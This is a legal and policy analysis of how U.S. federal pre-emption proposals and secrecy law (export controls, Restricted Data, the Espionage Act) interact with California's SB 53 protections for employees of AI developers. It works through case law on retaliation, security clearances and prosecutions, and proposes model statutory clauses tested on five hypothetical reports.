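The bill that followed the draft, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is narrower. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in incident reporting, outside audits, and transparency about catastrophic risk. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53 as one of the section's targets. Unlike section 121, section 9 has no expiry date of its own.

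None of the three areas is whistleblowing. The bill defines transparency as disclosure "by a developer", and incident reporting in the same way. A whistleblower's report comes from an employee acting on her own, and she is hard to treat as a developer because the bill defines a developer as an entity. Section 1107.1's ban on retaliation would therefore probably survive. The duty to share internal reports with directors every quarter is somewhat more likely to be overridden, since it requires the company to pass on information about catastrophic risk. But directors run the company, and Congress was presumably thinking of disclosure to outsiders.

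The bill would still weaken section 1107.1 indirectly. If Congress pre-empted most of SB 53's transparency chapter, a covered employee's right to report breaches of that chapter would become much less useful. Section 1102.5 would partly make up for this because it would cover reports that a company had broken the FRONTIER Act. However, section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets would still apply.

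| California protection | Section 121 of the draft | Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5, reports of lawbreaking by any employee | Survives | Survives |
| Section 1107.1, ban on retaliation and gagging policies | Doubtful, especially for reports made before deployment | Probably survives |
| Section 1107.1, internal reporting channel | Doubtful | Probably survives; the quarterly sharing rule is most exposed |
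| Common-law claim for wrongful dismissal | Survives | Probably survives as generally applicable law |

### The dispute over uniform rules

Supporters of pre-emption want companies to follow one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, in a statement published by Jay Obernolte's office, praised the FRONTIER Act for setting uniform standards in place of fifty different ones. President Trump has also demanded a single set of rules. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argued, however, that pre-emption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill pre-empting state law before Trahan agreed to do so.

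The sponsors can also argue that a federal system would send warnings to an agency that can act on them. Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order 90 days. The California Attorney General has no comparable power under SB 53. This is a good reason to build a federal channel, but not to close the state one, since state officials can pass a report to Commerce.

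Whistleblower advocates object to the federal protections that could replace California's. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch have criticised section 113 of the draft for leaving out reports of grave dangers that break no law. If section 121 also displaced section 1107.1, a covered employee in California could lose her existing protection for those reports without a clear federal substitute. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained more broadly to the Washington Examiner that the draft would replace a state minimum with a federal maximum.

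The case for uniformity is weaker for retaliation than for model testing. A company may have to run two sets of safety tests on the same model if two states require different ones, but it can follow the more generous whistleblower law everywhere, and a ban on punishing people for honest warnings is easy to obey. For secrecy, however, a company does need a single rule about who may receive a controlled file. Sections 121 and 9 would limit what California can require, but neither would establish which state or federal officials may see an employee's evidence.

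Other proposals are still changing. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and bills not passed by then lapse. Trahan's summary of 19 November calls for "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. That would be easy to apply if Congress passed no whistleblower rule, since any state rule would then be more protective. It would be much harder if Congress adopted the lawful-act limit. SB 53 would then protect more employees than the federal law, but some of them would have disclosed secrets illegally. A court would have to decide whether "more protective" refers to the whistleblower or to the public.

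## What courts and prosecutors can still do to a protected employee

A covered employee might be fired after warning officials about a dangerous model and attaching controlled material. Even if no court has held that federal law overrides the statute protecting her, she can still lose her lawsuit. The company can say it fired her for the attachment. If she does classified work, the government can withdraw her security clearance and keep secret evidence out of the lawsuit. Prosecutors can also charge her, whether or not she wins.

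### The claim that the company punished a security breach

Under both SB 53 and the federal bill, once the employee shows that her protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. "Clear and convincing" means highly probable, which is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

Many other whistleblowers face a harder test. In the Fifth Circuit's *Johnson v. Raytheon* (2024), a False Claims Act retaliation case, the employee had to prove that he would have kept his job but for the retaliation. The company only had to state a lawful reason, and he then had to show that it was a pretext.

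The federal bill uses the procedure in the aviation whistleblower statute, 49 U.S.C. 42121(b), which applies the two-stage test at the investigation stage and again at a hearing. The Labor Department may investigate only if the employee makes an initial showing that her report contributed to the dismissal, and it must stop if the company can already prove its defence. If investigators find reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, the department can order it to reinstate her before the hearing, and the company's objections do not suspend that order.

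An employee could also lose her claim by relying on the U.S. Senate bill's deadlines for filing suit. The bill lets her sue up to three years after she learns the key facts, but in most cases no more than six years after the violation. She must first complain to the Labor Department, however, and section 42121(b), whose procedure the bill borrows, allows only 90 days for that. The bill sets no other deadline for the complaint.

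The company's defence is stronger under the federal bill, whose lawful-act limit can leave an illegal attachment unprotected, than under SB 53.

A company might use *Koziara v. BNSF Railway* (2016) to extend this argument. After a track foreman reported an injury, the railway investigated the accident, learned that he had taken used ties from its property, and dismissed him for theft. He won before a jury under a railway safety statute that uses the section 42121(b) burdens, but the Seventh Circuit reversed. It held that although his report had led the railway to discover the theft, the report was not a contributing factor in his dismissal.

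An AI company could similarly say that it learned of a security breach only by reading the employee's report. But Koziara had taken the ties before he reported anything, whereas the AI employee would have broken the rule by making the report. If her managers had also complained about the warning itself, a court would have good reason to distinguish the two cases.

SB 53 could get the employee back to work sooner. Under it, judges must grant suitable temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. They must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline her for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". Sending the attachment is plainly related to the claim, but copying files that had nothing to do with the report probably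 isn't.

### Misconduct that the company discovers later

A company sometimes learns only during the lawsuit what an employee sent or copied. It can't claim that it dismissed her for something it didn't know about, but it can use that information to limit what she recovers.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *McKennon v. Nashville Banner Publ. Co* (1995). Christine McKennon had worked for a Nashville newspaper company for about thirty years when it dismissed her at 62. She sued for age discrimination. Before trial, she admitted that she had copied confidential financial documents, taken them home and shown them to her husband. She had wanted the copies as "insurance" because she feared losing her job. The lower courts held that her conduct ended her claim.

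The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because otherwise an employer could escape all liability for illegal discrimination. But it held that an employee in her position should generally not get her job back, or pay for future earnings instead. Back pay should normally run only from the dismissal to the day the employer discovered the misconduct. To limit back pay this way, the employer must prove that the misconduct was serious enough that it would have dismissed her for that alone.

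Suppose an AI company dismisses an employee on 1 January for warning the Attorney General, and learns on 1 July that she had also copied thousands of unrelated model outputs. If *McKennon* applies, she gets six months of back pay. The federal bill would double that to a year's pay, but she would not get her job back.

A protected employee could argue that *McKennon* doesn't fully apply to the federal bill. The age discrimination statute in that case lets judges grant whatever relief is appropriate, while the bill provides that relief "shall include" reinstatement. A court might still hesitate to reinstate someone the company could lawfully fire the next day. The California Supreme Court took an approach similar to *McKennon*'s in *Salas v. Sierra Chemical* (2014), a case under the state's anti-discrimination law, holding that misconduct discovered later could reduce a worker's remedies but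 did not bar his whole claim.

It is less clear whether the company could use the report itself in this way. If SB 53 protects the disclosure, the company could not lawfully dismiss her for it, so discovering it late shouldn't reduce her damages. Under the federal bill, an unlawful attachment would probably count against her.

The rule also gives employers a reason to search an employee's past for misconduct. In *McKennon* the Supreme Court took this concern seriously but expected awards of legal fees and the courts' procedural rules to deter most abuse. Melissa Hart, a law professor, argues in *Retaliatory Litigation Tactics* that the rule has in practice played a troubling role in civil rights cases. The problem could be worse at an AI company that logs every file its safety staff open, because an employer that searches the logs long enough may well find some breach of policy.

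### Losing a security clearance

The Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) set the rule that keeps most clearance disputes out of court. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State, lost his job after the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals.

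The Supreme Court held that the board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. A clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets, and the President's authority to make it comes mainly from his constitutional role as commander in chief. The board could still check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job required one, and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedures. The Court left room for Congress to authorize more review, but only if it did so specifically.

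In *Hall v. United States Department of Labor* (2007), the Tenth Circuit applied *Egan* to whistleblowers. David Hall, a chemist at the Army's Dugway test range, had reported environmental and safety hazards to federal and state agencies. He alleged that the Army retaliated by, among other things, recommending that he lose his clearance. After a 57-day hearing, an administrative law judge at the Labor Department agreed that the Army had retaliated and recommended substantial damages. The department's review board rejected that decision, and the Tenth Circuit upheld the board's ruling.

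The court held that the department could not examine the clearance decision, even as evidence of the Army's motives, because Congress had not expressly let it do so. The federal AI bill would send complaints to the same department but does not mention clearances. To prove that she lost her clearance because of her report, an employee would therefore need a separate law such as 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), the existing protection for clearance holders.

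Other plaintiffs have done little better. According to FEDweek, the D.C. Circuit in 2024 dismissed a former FBI employee's claims that the bureau had revoked his clearance because of his race, national origin and protected speech. HRD's *Court blocks federal employee's retaliation claim over stalled security clearance* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which a man lost after alleging that an immigration agency had deliberately delayed his clearance.

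### Private contractors and *Egan*

Egan and Hall both worked for the government. Courts disagree more about cases where a private company acts on a clearance decision, which is the situation an employee of an AI company would face.

The Tenth Circuit's *Beattie v. The Boeing Company* (1994) favours companies. Robert Beattie, a Boeing firefighter, lost access to the area where the company was building new presidential aircraft after a security manager questioned his loyalty because of his anti-nuclear activities. He sued Boeing for violating his right to free speech. Boeing's contract let it grant or refuse escorted access, subject to an Air Force override. The court held that Boeing was using authority delegated by the executive branch, so judges could not review its decision any more than they could review the Air Force's. But Beattie had asked the court to recognize a claim for damages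 directly under the Constitution, and Congress had not given him a right to sue like the one SB 53 gives covered employees.

The Ninth Circuit reached a different result in *Zeinali v. Raytheon Company* (2011). Hossein Zeinali, an engineer of Iranian descent, lost his job at Raytheon after the Defense Department refused him a clearance, and he sued under California's anti-discrimination law. He did not dispute the refusal but argued that Raytheon did not really require a clearance for his job, because it had kept at least two non-Iranian engineers for more than four years after they lost theirs. The court let his claim go ahead, since it could judge how Raytheon had treated its staff without reviewing the department's decision. It called *Beattie* an exception and warned that Raytheon's reading of *Egan* would essentially make contractors immune whenever an employee had lost a clearance.

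An employee at an AI company could make the same kind of argument. If the company dismissed her for losing a clearance but let other uncleared staff keep testing its commercial models, she could use that difference to show that the lost clearance was an excuse.

*Johnson v. Raytheon* is closer to her situation and less encouraging. Dana Johnson, an engineer on a secret Navy programme, told managers that Raytheon was misleading the Navy about equipment problems. The company later reported him to the Navy for suspected security violations. The Navy found that he had installed unauthorized software on a protected network, scanned the network more than a hundred times, and used another project's computer without permission. He lost his clearance, and Raytheon dismissed him.

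Johnson argued that Raytheon had monitored, reported and dismissed him in retaliation for his complaints. The Fifth Circuit held that it could not consider these claims, because deciding whether Raytheon's reasons were genuine would mean second-guessing the findings behind the revocation. His only other claim, that a security officer had told him not to discuss problems with the Navy, failed for other reasons. The court noted that he had offered no evidence about a possible transfer to less sensitive work, according to Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*. Judge Stephen Higginson dissented from the extension of *Egan* to a whistleblower's suit against a private company.

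The two Raytheon decisions are at least partly consistent. Zeinali accepted the government's decision and challenged what the company did with it, whereas Johnson had to show that the security findings were only an excuse. An AI employee would therefore benefit from evidence about how the company treated other staff and about jobs she could do without a clearance. If her company started the process by reporting her to the government, *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012) might also help, because the D.C. Circuit allowed a discrimination claim over a security referral if the people who made it knew that their information was false. *Rattigan* would not help her if the company had truthfully reported that she sent out a controlled file.

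The Ninth Circuit recently limited *Egan* further in *Gonzales v. Battelle Energy Alliance, LLC* (2026). Battelle, the contractor that runs the Idaho National Laboratory for the Energy Department, revoked a security officer's fitness-for-duty certificate over prescription painkillers and then dismissed him. The court upheld his victory in a disability case. Judges could review the revocation, even though he guarded nuclear material, because the certificate concerned his physical and psychological fitness, not whether he might reveal secrets. By similar reasoning, an AI company probably can't avoid review by describing its own internal access rules as a matter of national security.

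### When the evidence is secret

The state secrets privilege lets the federal government keep evidence out of a civil case if disclosing it would create a reasonable danger to national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rules in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after the widows of men killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege, and a judge then decides whether the claim is justified. A company cannot claim the privilege, but the government can intervene in a lawsuit between private parties to do so.

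If the judge accepts the government's claim of state secrets privilege, the case usually continues without the privileged evidence. But under *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (Ninth Circuit, 2010), the judge must dismiss the case if the plaintiff can't prove her claim without that evidence, if the defendant can't present a valid defence without it, or if continuing would create an unacceptable risk of revealing the secret.

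Jeffrey Sterling, a Black CIA officer, lost a race discrimination case against the agency in this way. To prove his claim, he needed to compare his assignments and performance with those of other officers, and almost all of that information was secret. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his case in *Sterling v. Tenet* (2005).

An AI employee's claim would usually depend less on secrets. She can prove that she sent a warning and then lost her job, and the jury need not see the weapon design she attached. The greater risk may come from the company's defence. If the company says it would have fired anyone who sent such a dangerous file, it may need to show what the file contained. A judge who could not admit that evidence might dismiss the whole case because the company could not present its defence, even though the law requires the company to prove it.

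The privilege is unlikely to affect cases that involve only unclassified export-controlled technology. A judge can seal the documents and limit access to US persons, much as courts protect trade secrets.

### Prosecutions of people who said they were exposing wrongdoing

Federal prosecutors have charged quite a few people who said they were acting in the public interest, mostly for giving classified information to journalists or publishers.

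| Defendant | Who received the information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew Diaz, Navy lawyer | A human rights lawyer | Court-martial conviction in 2007; six months in prison and dismissal from the Navy |
| Thomas Drake, National Security Agency official | A *Baltimore Sun* reporter, after earlier reports to officials | Felony charges dropped in 2011; one year of probation for a misdemeanour |
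| Chelsea Manning, Army analyst | WikiLeaks | Court-martial conviction in 2013; 35 years, later commuted to about seven |
| Edward Snowden, intelligence contractor | Journalists | Charged in 2013; never tried |
| Reality Winner, intelligence contractor | The Intercept, a news site | Guilty plea in 2018; 63 months |
| Daniel Hale, former Air Force analyst | A reporter | Guilty plea in 2021; 45 months |

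Good motives have been a weak defence. In *United States v. Morison* (1988), the Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction of a Navy analyst who had sent satellite photographs to a defence magazine. He argued that Congress meant the Espionage Act to apply to spies, not people who inform the press, but the court found no such limit in the Act's text. Motive can still affect the sentence, and prosecutors may consider it when deciding whether to charge someone.

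Diaz's case is the most worrying for an employee who reports in confidence. While serving at Guantánamo Bay in 2005, he anonymously mailed a list of detainees' names to a lawyer in New York because he thought the government was wrongly withholding them. The lawyer gave the list to a federal court instead of publishing it, but a court-martial still convicted Diaz of disclosing defence information, among other offences. The military's highest court upheld the conviction in 2010 and ruled that his motive was irrelevant to the disclosure charge. An employee who sends classified evidence to an unauthorized lawyer in the California Attorney General's office could also be convicted, however careful the lawyer is.

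Drake used official channels before he contacted the reporter. He helped the Defense Department's inspector general investigate waste in a surveillance programme, and he spoke to congressional investigators. Prosecutors charged him with unlawfully keeping defence documents, obstructing justice and lying to the FBI, but not with disclosing secrets to the reporter. His lawyers said that some of the documents came from his work with the inspector general. The case collapsed shortly before trial, when prosecutors withdrew evidence to avoid revealing classified details in court. A judge can dismiss criminal charges if the government won't release secret evidence that the defendant needs, which gives defendants an advantage over employees who sue.

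The case of Sterling, the CIA officer, allows a clearer comparison between official and press disclosures. In 2003 he told Senate Intelligence Committee staff about a secret operation to give Iran flawed nuclear designs. Prosecutors did not charge him over that conversation, but they later accused him of giving information about the operation to a *New York Times* reporter, which he denied. A jury convicted him in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

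No well-known prosecution has been for a confidential report to an official authorized to receive the information. That is some reassurance for the employee in the fifth test case, who sends a weapon design to the Energy Department's inspector general. But prosecutors have little to charge when a report is made properly, so the lack of cases is weak evidence of how they would treat her if she chose the wrong official or used an insecure system. Perhaps few people have made such reports, and the public rarely hears about cases that prosecutors decide not to bring.

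She could also be investigated even if prosecutors never charge her. Three of Drake's former colleagues and a former congressional staff member complained to the same inspector general in 2002. In 2007, FBI agents investigating a leak about warrantless surveillance searched their homes, but prosecutors never charged any of them. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had improperly revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department.

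### Restricted Data and export cases

The best-known criminal cases over Restricted Data involve people who tried to help foreign governments or sell to them. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer, offered submarine reactor secrets to someone he thought represented another country, and was sentenced in 2022 to more than nineteen years in prison. Such cases offer little guidance on how the law would treat an employee who gives a design to a state official to stop a weapon.

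The government can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance, under section 2280 of Title 42. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had no clearance and said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the government could control nuclear information that private people had worked out for themselves. An AI company's employee could face the same question if a model produced a nuclear weapon design.

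No well-known export prosecution involves a whistleblower, but the case of John Reece Roth shows that sharing technical data with foreign nationals inside the United States can lead to prison. Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with technical data from an Air Force drone project and took some of the data to China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he was sentenced to four years in prison. The university's export control officer had warned him that export rules covered the project, which helped prosecutors prove that he had acted willfully. An employee who sent a file to a foreign lawyer after a similar warning from her company's export office would give prosecutors the same kind of evidence.

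## Statutory wording that would settle the conflict, tested on the five cases

Congress could remove much of the employee's remaining risk with a few sentences amending the federal bill. The five model clauses below illustrate possible amendments. They are not published proposals, though some borrow from laws Congress has already passed.

### Five model clauses

A reasonable-belief clause would replace the lawful-act limit in section 3(a) of the U.S. Senate bill:

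> No employer may retaliate against an individual for providing information under this section if the individual reasonably believed that the law allowed the disclosure to that recipient.

Congress could instead delete "lawful". S. 4631, the contractor whistleblower bill in the Congressional Record (2026), has no such limit and requires only that the employee reasonably believe her information is evidence of wrongdoing or danger. Because that test concerns the employer's conduct, someone who knowingly sent a weapon design to an uncleared official could meet it, and employers would object, with some justification, to having to keep her. The model clause tests her belief about her own act. It protects only her job, so the government could still fine or charge her.

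An authorized-disclosure clause would deal with the government as well:

> A confidential report made by a secure method to an official listed in this section is an authorized disclosure. It does not violate the Export Control Reform Act, 22 U.S.C. 2778, 18 U.S.C. 793 or 798, the Atomic Energy Act, or any rule or order made under them.

Congress wrote something similar in December 2022 for reports about unidentified anomalous phenomena (UFOs). The U.S. Code's *Unidentified anomalous phenomena reporting procedures* required the Defense Department to set up a secure reporting mechanism. A report that complies with the mechanism is deemed to comply with rules and orders under Executive Order 13526 and the enforcement chapter of the Atomic Energy Act. It also does not violate section 798 "or other provision of law relating to the disclosure of information", and no non-disclosure agreement applies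 to it. Congress did not limit this protection to government staff or contractors.

This wording does more than the trade secret immunity, which excuses a person from liability, because it authorizes the disclosure itself. An authorized disclosure is not an offence, it satisfies the lawful-act limit, and the employer can't easily call it a security breach. But the 2022 law does not name section 793 or the export statutes. Its general wording very likely covers section 793, but a prosecutor could argue that export law regulates exports, not disclosures, so an AI version should name each statute.

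A split-report clause would separate the warning from the secret:

> An individual may send a report that contains no controlled detail to any recipient listed in this section. The individual may send classified information, Restricted Data, or technology that the recipient could not receive without a licence only to a federal office designated and cleared to receive it. The report remains protected whether or not that office acts.

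The Energy Department's whistleblower programme shows why Congress would have to protect the warning expressly. In its 2001 rule, the department interpreted the programme as covering only classified material and unclassified controlled nuclear information, a sensitive category that the Atomic Energy Act also protects. On that reading, the programme protects an employee who properly discloses a weapon design but not one who sends a plain warning about it.

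An honest-mistake clause would help an employee who tried to follow the rules:

> An individual who makes a reasonable attempt to find and use the right channel does not lose protection or incur liability for misjudging whether information was controlled or whether a recipient could receive it.

Such mistakes are likely. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that a frontier model's outputs can be export-controlled in some cases and not others, and that a weapons or cyber evaluation can release controlled information to whoever runs it. The employee may therefore have to classify text that nobody has seen before. The Energy Department programme is a partial precedent. The U.S. Code requires her to take "appropriate steps" to protect the information under official guidance and to have a reasonable belief about what it proves, but the programme protects her only from reprisals.

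Finally, a quick-answer clause would spare her some of the guessing:

> Within five working days of a request, a designated federal office must tell the individual whether information is controlled, under which law, and who may receive it. No employer or agency may treat a late answer as evidence that the individual acted unreasonably.

The Energy Department already reviews documents in this way, but without a deadline. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Do you have to submit the documents for classification review* (2014), the employee gives the inspector general any marked documents, and any unmarked ones from a classified or controlled subject area. The inspector general forwards them to the department's Office of Classification. If the employee plans to report orally, she must first describe in detail what she wants to disclose. Commerce's rules provide for an export classification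 within 14 days, but are designed for exporters. An employee who does not know which regime applies might have to ask several departments, so Congress should make one office responsible for getting her a single answer.

That office would also need to collect the material safely. The Energy Department's rule requires whistleblowers to produce classified documents only on approved equipment and store them in approved facilities. An AI model may already have produced the design on a company's ordinary servers, in which case the employee could not follow the rule. She should be able to call the office without describing the design and have a cleared official come to her.

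### What Congress and federal agencies can each change

Only Congress can give private employees a federal claim against their employers or create a defence to a federal crime. The reasonable-belief clause therefore needs an act of Congress, as do the criminal protections in the authorized-disclosure and honest-mistake clauses. But many of the offences depend on licences and authorizations that agencies control. In those cases an agency can make a disclosure lawful by changing its own rules, and the disclosure would then also satisfy the lawful-act limit.

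The Commerce Department could create a licence exception for confidential reports to state officials and lawyers who are foreign persons. It could also announce that it will not fine people for honest mistakes in such reports. The State Department could amend its exemption for transfers to federal agencies, which now applies only when an agency has asked for the data.

The Energy Department has less freedom. It could authorize more people to receive Restricted Data, usually after a background investigation. Disclosures to those people would then not violate section 2277. It could also add a deadline to its document review. But it could not extend the programme to companies without an Energy Department contract, because Congress limited who is covered.

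The President could authorize new recipients of classified information by amending the executive order. Agencies and presidents can act faster than Congress, but their successors can reverse the changes just as fast, so an employee would have to check that an exception still existed on the day she sent her report.

Congress or the agencies would also have to choose the federal office that receives controlled detail. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that an executive order that month told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for assessing frontier models. These agencies are candidates because the staff who run those assessments should have the clearances and technical skill to judge a whistleblower's evidence.

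The Office of Rep. Obernolte's draft *The Great American AI Act* (2026) would set up another channel, at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Members of the public could confidentially report critical safety incidents, and only staff with a specific need to know could see the reports. The center's director would have to review developers' reports but could ignore everyone else's. A separate channel for reporting catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models would be open only to large developers. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports, so the channel would need a rule to keep secrets out of their copies.

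### What California can change

California can bar companies from punishing their staff and decide which reports its own laws protect, but it can't authorize a release that federal law forbids. Federal law defines the offence and determines who may receive the secret, and under the Supremacy Clause a state legislature can't change either. If California declared its Attorney General an authorized recipient of Restricted Data, a federal court would ignore it.

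The state could instead direct secrets to the federal government. The Legislature could define "federal authority", since SB 53 leaves it unclear whether a member of Congress counts, as Luskin (2025) observes in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. It could then add a rule like this:

> An employee may report a danger to any recipient listed in this section. If federal law forbids that recipient to receive certain details, the employee may send those details only to a federal authority allowed to receive them.

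This wording would give employees slightly less protection on paper, because SB 53 doesn't currently exclude disclosures that federal law forbids. But with that exclusion, courts would have little reason to hold that federal law overrides the section. The section would still depend on federal cooperation, because California can't make a federal office accept a file, answer questions about it or investigate.

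California could fix the internal channel without federal help. The Legislature could let a developer omit from its quarterly reports any information that federal law forbids it to release to a particular officer or director. It could also protect more people who send plain warnings by extending section 1102.5 to cover reports of serious dangers that involve no violation of law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* identifies the lack of this coverage as the section's most important gap.

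A more ambitious option is an agreement to give security clearances to a few lawyers in the California Attorney General's office. The 2010 executive order on clearances for state officials would allow this, and the Energy Department could separately authorize access to Restricted Data. If one of those lawyers had a need to know and received the design on an approved system, the report in the fourth test case would become lawful. Someone outside the federal government could then understand the evidence and tell whether federal officials were ignoring it.

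But the lawyer could not show the design to an uncleared supervisor or use it freely in court. The 2010 order generally bars state offices from keeping anything above the Secret level unless a federal agency runs the site. The federal government could also withdraw the clearances, and courts would be reluctant to review its reasons. The arrangement would work best when federal and state officials trusted each other, but the Justice Department now has a task force for challenging state AI laws.

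### The clauses applied to the five test cases

The table shows what each clause would add to the federal bill. "Job" means protection from the employer, and "lawful" means the government could not punish the disclosure.

| Test case | Reasonable belief | Authorized disclosure | Split report | Honest mistake | Quick answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning without controlled detail, to the California Attorney General | No change; already lawful | No change | Job expressly protected, even if a federal office does nothing | Helps if the warning reveals more than she realised | Optional |
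| 2. Export-controlled technology, to a US-citizen lawyer in that office | No change; already lawful | No change | No change, because the lawyer needs no licence | Helps if the lawyer turns out to be a foreign person | Confirms that she may send it |
| 3. The same technology, through the internal channel, to a foreign director | Job protected if she reasonably expected the company to remove the detail | No help; a director is not an official | Summary goes to the board, detail to the federal office | Job protected and no liability, on the same condition | Warns her not to upload the outputs |
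| 4. Restricted Data, to the California Attorney General | Job protected only if she reasonably thought she could send it | Lawful if sent securely, but the design reaches an uncleared office | Warning protected; design not | May help a software engineer, but rarely a nuclear weapons tester | Directs her to a cleared office first |
| 5. Restricted Data, to the Energy Department's inspector general | Job protected if her belief was reasonable | Lawful if sent securely, whoever opens it | Job protected and lawful if the office is designated and she follows its instructions | Job protected and no liability if she took reasonable care | Tells her how to send it |

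In the second case, the employee can already lawfully show export-controlled technology to a US citizen in California. If Congress wrote a split-report clause that required her to send all "controlled" material to a federal office, she would lose protection for a report that is lawful today. The model clause therefore restricts technology only when the recipient would need a licence.

None of the federal clauses fully solves the third case. They protect the employee, but SB 53 would still require the company to share her report with the director. California's amendment on quarterly reports would fix that requirement. Until it takes effect, a split report at least lets her send the outputs elsewhere.

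In the fourth case, the effect of the reasonable-belief clause depends on what she got wrong. If she had no reason to think the design was Restricted Data, she has not violated section 2277, and the clause mainly protects her in a dispute with her employer. If she knew it was Restricted Data but thought California law allowed her to send it, because SB 53 lists the Attorney General as a recipient, a jury might find that mistake reasonable, in which case she would keep her job. A prosecutor could still charge her, since a mistake about the law is rarely a defence. Congress could avoid this result by stating that a state whistleblower law does not authorize the release of federal secrets, and by requiring companies to tell their staff so.

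In the fourth case, the authorized-disclosure clause makes the whistleblower's disclosure lawful but puts the public at risk, because the state office has no approved place to keep a weapon design. Congress avoided this problem in the 2022 law by authorizing reports through one secure mechanism instead of to a long list of people. An AI law should do the same for classified information and Restricted Data, and let the wider list of officials receive only export-controlled technology.

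### Delay, capture, over-classification and accidental spread

A slow answer is of little use to someone trying to stop a release. The June 2026 executive order asks companies to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give Commerce 60 days for its first look at a report, and an AI whistleblower who had to wait that long could easily miss the whole review. Five working days is ambitious for a difficult nuclear question, but the office could give a provisional answer and tell her to treat the material as secret until it gives a final one. She should never have to wait before sending a plain warning.

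The reviewing agency may also have an interest in the outcome of its review. In the Energy Department's programme, the department's own classification office decides whether evidence against the department is secret. FAS's *Controls on Unclassified Info Invoked to Evade FOIA* reports that the department once lost a freedom-of-information case over records about a test reactor, then designated parts of them as unclassified controlled nuclear information. The department admitted that those documents had never been treated that way before, and that it had not applied the label to information about the reactor since 1992. The label may have been correct, but the timing gives whistleblowers a reason to distrust the department's decisions about its own records.

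Designating at least two federal offices in different departments would reduce this danger, since an employee could avoid the one she was complaining about. An independent reviewer could hear challenges to a classification. The split-report clause also helps, because over-classification can't stop an employee from warning the state unless officials treat the warning itself as secret. They might well do so if the warning concerns a classified government project, so Congress should require the office to include with its answer to her a version of the warning that she may send to anyone on the list.

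More recipients mean more chances of a leak, and even cleared officials make mistakes. The U.S. Code has had provisions since 1998 on preventing and reporting accidental releases of Restricted Data when agencies declassify old files. Legitimate sharing can also spread a report. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, as printed in the Congressional Record, would let Commerce pass whistleblowers' information to foreign law enforcement under assurances of confidentiality. A cleared office should therefore record every copy and remove the employee's evidence from her email and personal devices as soon as it can. Removing that evidence might reduce the risk more than any limit on recipients, because her laptop probably holds the least secure copy of a weapon design.

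### The July 2026 proposals on public disclosure

The most detailed published amendments to the federal bill come from the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, the two groups behind the July 2026 paper by Gitau and colleagues. The paper would protect an employee who goes to the press, researchers or the public in any of three situations:

- she has already reported internally or externally, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period;
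- she reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health;
- she reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The paper addresses secrecy law in only one sentence, which excludes classified information. It does not mention export controls or Restricted Data, and its proposal would leave the lawful-act limit in place. The proposal's effect would therefore vary between regimes, and not always sensibly.

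Under the EAR, the proposal could protect more than its supporters intend. Section 734.7 generally removes unclassified technology from the regulations once someone makes it available to the public without restriction, including by posting it online. An employee who needs a licence to show one foreign lawyer a method for modifying a pathogen may therefore not need one to publish it. Publication could then be lawful, and the proposal would protect her job if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent. The ITAR are stricter, because the State Department has taken the position that people need approval before they put technical data in the public domain.

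The paper's wording does not clearly cover Restricted Data. The Energy Department counts it as classified, but Executive Order 13526 treats it separately. If a private company's model produced a weapon design, an employee could argue that the exclusion for classified information did not apply. The lawful-act limit would probably still defeat her claim, since she would have reason to believe that someone would use a workable design against the United States if she published it. Naming Restricted Data in the exclusion would be safer.

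The federal employees' whistleblower statute already protects some disclosures made directly to the public. The air marshal Robert MacLean won at the Supreme Court under that statute after going to a reporter. Gitau and colleagues overlook it when they call letting employees disclose directly to the public unprecedented in the United States. Congress could copy the statute's limits on disclosures to the press, which would exclude both Restricted Data and classified information from protection. It would still need a separate exclusion for unclassified technical detail that could help someone make a weapon, because the export rules may not prevent its publication.

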